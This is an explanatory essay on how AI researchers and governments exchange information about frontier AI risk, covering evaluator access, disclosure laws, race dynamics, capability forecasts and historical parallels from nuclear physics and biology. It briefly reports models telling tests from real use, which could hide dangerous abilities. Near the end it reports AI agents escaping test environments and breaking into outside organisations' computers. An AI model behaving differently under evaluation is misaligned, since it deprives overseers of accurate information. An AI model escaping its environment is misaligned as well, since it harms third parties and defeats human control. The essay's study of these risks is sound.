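# Dialogue between scientists and governments on AI risk, and what the AI summits have achieved

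## What scientists and governments need from each other on AI

Since 2023, researchers who build and study advanced artificial intelligence have talked regularly with governments about its risks, through open letters, parliamentary hearings, international summits, government institutes that test AI models, and private meetings between experts from rival countries. Each side has something the other lacks. The researchers know, or are best placed to find out, what the newest systems can do and how they fail. Governments can pass laws, force companies to hand over information, and bargain with other states.

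Most of the dialogue concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming or operating a computer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a survey for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no threshold for model size or training computing power because the boundary moves with the technology.

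Frontier AI development is also concentrated in a few countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost two-thirds of the notable models released in 2024 came from the United States, and about a quarter came from China. Most governments therefore have no frontier developer in their own country to question.

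### Who knows what

On 5 December, the rival AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. They describe the report as a step they took themselves and mention no law that required it. A university cryptographer or a member of parliament could learn what those models could do only if the companies, or officials the companies had told, chose to disclose it.

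Company staff know the most about their models, including what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this information never leaves the company. The leading firms also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why these systems deserve separate attention. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including those the customer versions would refuse. An in-house system may also be able to read private code, alter experimental code or launch the training of further models. Models used only in-house don't produce the user complaints, press coverage and probing by competitors that follow when a model is sold. There is also no standard procedure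 for reporting on models in internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

But even a company's own developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a company's checks could miss a dangerous ability. More disclosure would not answer some of governments' questions, because nobody knows the answers yet.

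Outside evaluators see parts. These are specialist organisations, some private and some governmental, that test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort their access into levels:

- With **black-box** access, an evaluator can put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning.
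- **Grey-box** access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- **White-box** access opens the whole model, including its internal activity as it works, and lets the evaluator train it further.

Evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. The private evaluator Apollo Research and the British government's testing institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions may miss a dangerous ability that it did not show, and so wrongly report that the model is safe. Companies have reason to be cautious, since deeper access could expose trade secrets and a leaked account of a model's weak points would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies could probably manage those risks with safeguards that other industries already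 use. For now, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outsiders get.

Most university academics have even less access to frontier models. They cannot afford to rebuild one to check a company's account of it, so they depend on released models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, help them a good deal because researchers can examine their inner workings without asking permission.

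Ministers and legislators rely mostly on others to tell them about AI. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power and medicines. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. AI companies have to tell governments much less before they release a product, although that has begun to change.

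California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is one of the first attempts. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the bill's text, reproduced by the law firm Sidley Austin. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to the think tank Brookings. State officials may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so officials may learn of incidents that academics and voters never hear about. The companies also write the risk summaries themselves, and Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 neither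 requires them to hand over the underlying test data nor provides an independent way to check what they wrote. They found the same gaps in New York's RAISE Act. Under European Union rules, developers must provide a detailed report on each model they put on the market, but for purely internal systems the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety and security arrangements.

### What only governments can do

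If a company's researchers persuade their managers to hold back a model for two more months of testing, a less careful competitor may take customers in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between speed and safety. They add that much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, which weakens the developer's incentive to prevent it. Only a government can make a law that binds every developer in a market, and such a law takes away much of the advantage of being careless.

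A government can also compel disclosure, where a researcher can only ask. Kwon and Casper identify a problem with how this power would work under a bill before the US Congress. The bill would let regulators demand code, data and the model itself, but they would already have to know which company to investigate, and a system used only inside a company is not visible to them. As Kwon and Casper put it, "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". This is perhaps the best argument for dialogue, because officials can use their legal power once a knowledgeable scientist has told them where to look.

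Scientists also need governments to negotiate with other states. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in a second, and the harm can occur in a third. A firm that dislikes strict rules may move to a country with looser ones, and a country that slows its own developers may worry that others will not. Scientists from two countries can agree on what the danger is, but they cannot promise each other that their governments will act. Agreements between governments also have drawbacks, because negotiations take a long time and states give up some freedom to set rules that suit them.

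Governments do not always use these powers. The US federal government has most of the leading developers within its jurisdiction, but has so far relied mainly on requests. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the administration's order could give security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but companies take part by choice and the government gains no authority to block a launch. Officials completed the testing framework in August 2026, but the White House had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a bill that would go much further but was still a draft. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably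 stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, but one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Scientists cannot remove this dilemma, but they can help by producing evidence sooner.

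### The risks under discussion

Researchers divide up the risks in different ways. Four kinds come up again and again:

- **Misuse:** people use AI to do harm, for instance in fraud, cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.
- **Concentration of power:** a company, a government or a small group uses its hold over AI to gain power that nobody else can check.
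- **Wider social harm:** ordinary, lawful use of AI costs people their jobs, weakens their judgement or degrades the information they rely on.

Qiao and colleagues find that AI misuse has already done real damage, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Governments therefore need scientists more for some risks than for others. A ministry can ask the police and the banks about AI-assisted fraud, but it has few sources on loss of control other than the people who study the models.

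### Kinds of talks and kinds of promise

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments and so tend to keep to their instructions. Track 2 talks are between private experts only, such as academics and retired officials, who can explore ideas and change their minds but cannot commit a government. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and private experts together, so that an official can hear a technical argument and try out a response without opening a formal negotiation. Scientists hold most of their international discussions in Tracks 1.5 and 2, and whatever they agree there still has to reach someone with authority.

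The outcomes of meetings vary just as much. A law is binding, and a court or regulator can penalise those who break it. A declaration states shared aims that governments endorse at a summit, but it has no legal force. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state, and no law or penalty enforces it.

Britain's record shows that a government can promote international declarations on AI safety without passing laws to match. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) credits Britain with the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China, in 2023. Britain also set up an institute to study the risks, but had still passed no law on the development of frontier AI when the paper was written. Even so, governments care about what they sign. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement at the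 2025 Paris summit (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, RUSI).

A voluntary promise can also become law. Several companies voluntarily began publishing safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities. California now requires such frameworks from large developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a voluntary promise and a law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do use it to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes whether or not they sign.

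### The channels

The table gives a starting date or a few landmarks for each channel. A fifth summit is due in Geneva in June 2027.

| Channel | Dates |
|---|---|
| Letters, testimony and briefings | March 2023: open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| AI summit series | Bletchley Park, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026 |
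| Company promises | May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Scientific reports | January 2025 and February 2026: *International AI Safety Report*, first and second editions; July 2026: preliminary report of the UN scientific panel |
| Government testing institutes | 2023: Britain sets up its AI Safety Institute |
| Talks between the United States and China | May 2024: officials meet in Geneva |
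| United Nations | August 2025: the General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |

These channels differ too much for a single measure of success, but four plain questions can be put to all of them.

1. **Does the government learn something it did not know?** The report on the cryptographic weaknesses clearly passes. A speech that repeats a published paper may still be useful, but mainly because it gets an official to pay attention.
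2. **Can the scientist speak independently?** The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that hopes to sell it.
3. **Does anyone act on what the scientist said?** Action might mean a law, a delayed release or a new test. An invitation to come back next year does not count.
4. **Does the exchange continue between meetings?** An official who hears from scientists once a year will spend much of that year working from a picture of models that newer ones have already replaced.

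## Should AI researchers speak openly to governments and the public?

A researcher who learns something worrying about a new model can brief an official in private, publish the finding, or say in public what she thinks governments should do about it. An argument for one of these may give little support to the others.

### Four arguments for openness

The simplest argument starts from the knowledge gap between companies and governments:

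1. A government can manage a risk only if it knows about it.
2. Company staff and a few outside testers hold much of the relevant knowledge.
3. No law makes them pass most of it on.
4. So they should volunteer it.

Volunteering is harder than it sounds. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, unusually deep access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Officials can therefore read the conclusions but must take much of the reasoning on trust. The argument also applies mainly to officials. Members of the public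 can't inspect a company or order a test, so they need the information for a different reason, which the next argument supplies:

1. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether anyone runs it.
2. Advanced AI may expose everyone to serious risks, including people who never use it.
3. People can't have a say about a risk they haven't heard of.
4. So researchers should tell the public.

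Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the work on the *International AI Safety Report*, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that a small group in a handful of countries was making the choices about AI, and argued that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

The first premise may not hold for small risks. Every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians without asking them, and few people object. The argument therefore depends on AI risks being large, which some researchers deny. But it would be odd to let the people who create a risk also decide whether it is small enough to ignore. Democracies usually leave that decision to legislatures, which is a reason to inform voters even while experts disagree.

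A further argument concerns competition between companies:

1. Each company does better by racing ahead, whatever its rivals do.
2. They would all do better if they all held back.
3. Only an outside party can change what each company gains from racing.
4. Governments could be that party, but they will act only if someone shows them that the race is dangerous.
5. So researchers should show them.

The table gives an example with two companies, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

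| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races either way, B reasons likewise, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. A government could change this by fining any company that races. With a fine of 2, racing gets A 2 if B holds back and −1 if B races, so A does better by holding back in both cases. Any fine above 1 has this effect.

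Companies may not face the payoffs in this table, though. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and added, "They can." He called the race a product of the companies' own choices. If a company feared the race enough to value winning it at 2 rather than 4, it would race only if it weren't sure that its rival would hold back. The government might then need no fine, only inspectors who can confirm that both companies are holding back. Outsiders can't easily tell which table is right, since that depends on what managers would do if their rivals stopped. Senior staff may know, and could tell governments about this as well as about test results.

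Neither remedy applies to a company abroad. Two governments can also face the same choice as companies A and B, and there is no world government to fine them.

### How fast a law goes out of date

The last argument, about lead time, follows from the evidence dilemma. If governments that wait for firm evidence will probably act too late, researchers should speak before the evidence is complete.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

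Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement. If the length of tasks that AI models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 6.7 times in that period, a roughly 100-fold increase. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. By the time a law drafted then came into force, models would be able to do tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

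*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found a longer doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The next table shows how many times longer horizons would be at each rate when the law takes effect.

| Doubling time | Law takes 12 months | Law takes 18 months | Law takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 32 | 100 |
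| 7 months | 3 | 6 | 11 |

At the faster rate, the factor falls from 100 to 32 if an early warning brings the law into force six months sooner.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Over two years, though, a doubling time 10% longer or shorter would turn the factor of 100 into about 67 or about 170. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible systematic error moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate that is only about four months of progress, so it affects when the problem arrives more than how large it is.

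The choice of tasks is a bigger worry. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR also knows that checkable tasks are easier for models. In its November tests it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

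Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. A projection from benchmarks gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for September 2026. His estimate from OpenAI's real work is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. He also finds that the real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. A factor of 100 is probably much too high for messy office work, but it may be closer to correct for hacking, because an attacker can check immediately whether an attack has worked.

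Other forecasters expect the time to run out sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. The term roughly means AI researchers so capable that a company would rather have them alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A law that took 24 months from December 2026 would come into force in December 2028, about a year or more after that.

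Lead time also affects what kind of law to ask for. A rule that lets a regulator revise its tests will last longer than one written around what models could do in 2026, which will soon be out of date at either rate in the table.

### Objections and replies

Warnings can start the race they are meant to prevent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany could be working on one. The letter helped start the American effort that built the bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein later regretted signing. An AI researcher who tells a defence ministry that some future system could overpower any rival is, in effect, giving the ministry a reason to acquire that system.

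Silence from researchers would do little to prevent a race now, since companies advertise their models' capabilities and governments already compete over them. But telling a government that whoever builds advanced AI first will win encourages it to race, while telling it that nobody knows how to control such AI, including whoever builds it first, gives it less reason to hurry. It also helps to tell several governments the same thing at the same time, because a government briefed in secret would see the briefing as an advantage. Even so, a minister can hear that nobody knows how to control AI and still decide to race.

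A full account of how a model breaks a cipher, or of which laboratory steps it makes easier, can help attackers. Researchers can usually disclose that a danger exists without explaining how to reproduce it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. But outsiders can't check a claim without seeing the evidence, so a company that wants to look impressive can make the same announcement as one that is telling the truth. Withholding details works best when an independent reviewer who is allowed to see them can confirm the claim.

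Experts disagree, and false alarms reduce trust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Radiologists are still employed. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative website Townhall, Bolt (2026) used Hinton's admission of error about jobs to dismiss AI "doomerism" in general, including warnings unrelated to jobs.

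Recent forecasts of AI capabilities, however, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

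Todd's own forecasts are among those he scored. His verdict also does not hold in every case. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a one-year survey were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on a hacking benchmark, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now.

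Together with Hinton's mistake, this suggests that experts have expected AI's capabilities too late and sometimes its economic effects too early. A researcher who gives a separate probability for each risks losing less trust when one prediction turns out wrong. Disagreement among experts is also a weaker reason for silence than it looks. If engineers disagreed over whether a wing had a 1% or a 20% chance of failing, the airline would ground the aircraft. Disagreement is a stronger reason for silence when some competent experts put the risk near zero.

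Some people also suspect that companies talk about danger because it benefits them. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, and they can encourage governments to require costly licences, which may keep smaller rivals out. Using licences this way would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to govern it for its own benefit. The AI ethics researchers Gebru and Bender add in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that talk of a "runaway model" shifts the blame from the company to its product.

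Bengio answered the charge of a "marketing stunt" by saying that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. Independent confirmation is the right kind of answer, provided the experts have enough access to check. A company can also be correct even when its claims serve its own interests. Gebru and Bender's point about blame is compatible with strict rules, because a government can hold a company responsible if its model breaks into someone's computers without deciding whether the model "ran away".

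### Facts, values and the choices on offer

Scientists may also present their values as facts. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles a scientist can play. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions that officials ask. An "issue advocate" argues for one policy, and an "honest broker" sets out the range of policies open to the government and what each would probably do. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to scientists who claim that the science alone requires the policy they prefer.

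AI researchers can easily slide from reporting a finding to stating a policy preference. "This model helped beginners complete more steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure" is a finding. "So the government must license it" also depends on how much weight to give to safety, free research and cheap medicines, and a biologist has no special authority on that. Researchers can fairly easily address this by saying which part is the finding and which is the preference. Being an honest broker is harder, since few individuals know the whole range of policies. Pielke thinks committees with varied members are better placed to do it.

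An honest broker on AI would have to include resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which many warnings leave out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that governments should put much more effort into it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI has effects. This view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The three also argue that many company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics mistakenly treat the model as the only thing that matters, which leads the critics to concentrate on slowing it down.

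Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain time. They want alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to be one defence among many, partly because they expect very capable models to stay widely available. This changes who counts as an expert for a government. A hospital's computer manager may know better than any AI researcher what would happen if an attack shut down the hospital's systems for a week.

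Resilience suits the lead-time problem well, because a hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer whether AI time horizons double every 3.6 months or every seven. Resilience helps less against loss of control, where the fear is that systems will keep acting against whatever defences people set up. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they have begun testing for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. How much a government should rely on resilience alone depends a good deal on whether that result holds for later agents.

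### Quiet influence or blunt speech

People who think AI could be catastrophic have disagreed about how frankly to say so. Many of them work in or near government. A common argument is that stopping the development of the most powerful AI would be best, but no government will do it. If an adviser asks for it, she will look extreme, and officials will then ignore her on the modest measures they might accept. On this view, she should ask only for the modest measures and not mention that she would prefer to stop development.

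Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, called this lying in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They argued that hiding a belief in a way that "predictably leads people to believe false things" is a lie, whatever the motive. They also thought it a bad strategy. Each person who keeps quiet makes the next person who speaks look more extreme, so a view that many hold privately can seem to belong to a few cranks. As in the race between companies A and B, silence is safer for each adviser but leaves all of them worse off.

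Some of their targets said the description did not fit. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, replied under *Lying is cowardice not strategy* that he gives honest answers and often says that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. He usually adds that this would be costly and politically hard, and so would need clearer evidence of danger. Someone with that view does not want an immediate halt, so he is not hiding a wish for one. Another commenter found the essay misleading and needlessly hostile, and disputed its claim that many people privately put the chance of everyone dying above 10% but had not said so publicly.

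In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a contributor called OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, agreed that people who hold back their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, and said she had once made much the same complaint. But after moving to Washington she had more sympathy for those who work with governments, and the words "lying" and "cowardice" seemed wrong to her. A follow-up essay, *On lies and liars*, responded to readers who had said that leaving something out is not lying. One of them had pointed out that witnesses in court must swear separately to tell "the whole truth".

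The courtroom comparison does not help either side much, because an adviser has sworn no oath and an official has not asked her about everything. How the official will use a partial answer matters more. If he asks how to write a testing rule, she can answer without giving her views on human extinction. But if he asks whether the rule would be enough, and she thinks it falls far short, a soothing reply deceives him about what he most needs to know. She can avoid this by saying both what she would ideally want and what she is asking for now.

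*A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* advises people to state their beliefs bluntly, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and take it less seriously. The belief itself can be moderate, for example that AI poses a real threat to human survival and that society should do more about it. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) calls on people inside the AI companies to do the same. Many of them joined to make AI safer and privately think the race is unacceptable, but they have more to lose by speaking out than outside campaigners do.

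Alfour has since shifted his emphasis, saying in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard the argument about extinction, while think tanks behave as if policymakers had heard it and were unconvinced. He is describing a campaign he started, so he has a stake in this diagnosis. If he is right, much of the worry about sounding respectable is premature, and the first job is to get more meetings with policymakers.

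### What happened when physicists spoke

Nuclear physicists tried both private advice and public speech. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent a secret report to the War Department. The Nobel laureate James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard. The scientists argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. They warned that secrecy would protect the American lead for a few years at most and that a surprise attack would wreck the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons.

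The Franck Report was right that the American lead in nuclear weapons would be short, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But it had no effect on the decision to use the bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report's date. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and recommended direct military use. The panel ended its advice by saying that its members had no special competence in political and military questions. Giving such advice under the authority of science is close to what Pielke criticizes.

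The case supports the lead-time argument better than the knowledge-gap one. Officials had the physicists' knowledge, but it reached them late and through one secret channel, while more senior scientists advised the opposite. The physicists were more successful after the war, when they could speak publicly. Their campaign helped put American atomic energy under civilian control in 1946.

The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists first met in 1957, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. These were mostly unofficial (Track 2) talks, but many participants had influence with their governments. At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to catch secret underground tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy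 that December. The two governments still couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

Political scientists have tried to establish how much such meetings mattered. Peter Haas gave them a useful concept in 1992, the "epistemic community". This is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments facing a technical problem they don't understand may turn to such a network, which then shapes how they see their interests.

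Emanuel Adler applied the concept to arms control in the same year, in *The Emergence of Cooperation*. He studied a group of American scientists and strategists who argued in the late 1950s that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a nuclear war started by accident or in panic. It followed, to many people's surprise, that missile defences could make war more likely, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Some members of the group joined Kennedy's administration, and others took the argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere. The Soviet premier still argued in 1967 that missile defences were plainly good, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them.

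In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista examined the Soviet side using archives and memoirs that had become available after the Cold War. He found that Soviet scientists took foreign colleagues' arguments on nuclear testing and missile defence to their own leaders. Reaching those leaders was difficult in such a centralised state, but a scientist who did could change policy quickly. Scientists in the United States could easily find someone in government to listen, but Congress or the armed services could then block the result.

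This is good evidence that the scientists had influence, but not that it was decisive. The Cuban missile crisis and the cost of missile defences also pushed both governments towards agreement, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. AI researchers are also in a weaker position than the group Adler described. Physicists who disagreed about policy still agreed about what a hydrogen bomb would do, whereas Bengio, Kapoor and Gebru disagree about what AI is likely to do. The field as a whole is therefore not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, though it may contain several.

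### What happened when biologists paused

Molecular biologists acted earlier than the physicists had. By 1974 they could join DNA from different species, and some worried that a bacterium carrying harmful genes might escape and spread disease. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and laboratories broadly complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and loosened them later as the work proved safer than people had feared.

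Asilomar shows that scientists can raise an alarm on incomplete evidence, turn out to have been too worried, and keep the public's trust. It helped that the precautions they proposed were easy to relax. Their pause is harder to copy, because in 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. An AI company that pauses today loses customers to a rival, as in the first table.

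The meeting's organisers also set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and asked mainly how to do the research safely. Journalists and a few lawyers attended, but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences but complained that they were making public policy "in private". The argument from the right to decide supports his complaint, because the researchers had told the public about the risk but kept the decision for themselves.

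Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a say in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council held public hearings, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents. The board included a nurse and a structural engineer, but no molecular biologist. Its members questioned scientists from both sides for several months, then recommended that the work go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. The council made those safeguards law in February 1977.

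## Letters, testimony and briefings: how warnings reach governments

An AI researcher who wants to warn a government can sign an open letter, testify in public or ask for a private meeting. A letter shows officials how many experts share a worry, but they can't question the signatories. A witness has to answer follow-up questions on the record. In a private meeting, officials can also admit that they don't understand something.

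### Open letters

Berg's letter of 1974 asked other biologists to put off certain experiments, and they did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made a similar appeal about AI. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. The institute eventually counted more than 30,000 signatures.

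No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. No government imposed a moratorium either, but a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own letter. They thought parts of the original letter were alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked President Biden and the head of the European Commission to call an international summit.

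In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, perhaps because it committed them to nothing. It also contained no request that a government could grant or refuse.

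After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it very carefully. About a week later he announced that Britain would host the first AI summit. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, so that meeting may also have contributed to the decision. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

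Letter writers asked governments for more in 2025. That September, over 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. They suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the final list to governments. Two days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, three months before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was still proposing a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as something all countries could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

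In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The range of signatories made the letter hard to dismiss as partisan, but it did not persuade Trump. Eleven months later he used "superintelligence" as a term of praise and said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

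### The letter of October 2026

During tests in 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) escaped their test environments and got into outside organisations' computers. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries responded with a more practical letter than earlier ones. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register, eventually public, of serious security incidents. They wanted developers to keep advanced models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to begin strict containment immediately without waiting for the new body. Six companies had made voluntary promises in a White House accord a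 month earlier, but the signatories argued that such promises were not enough.

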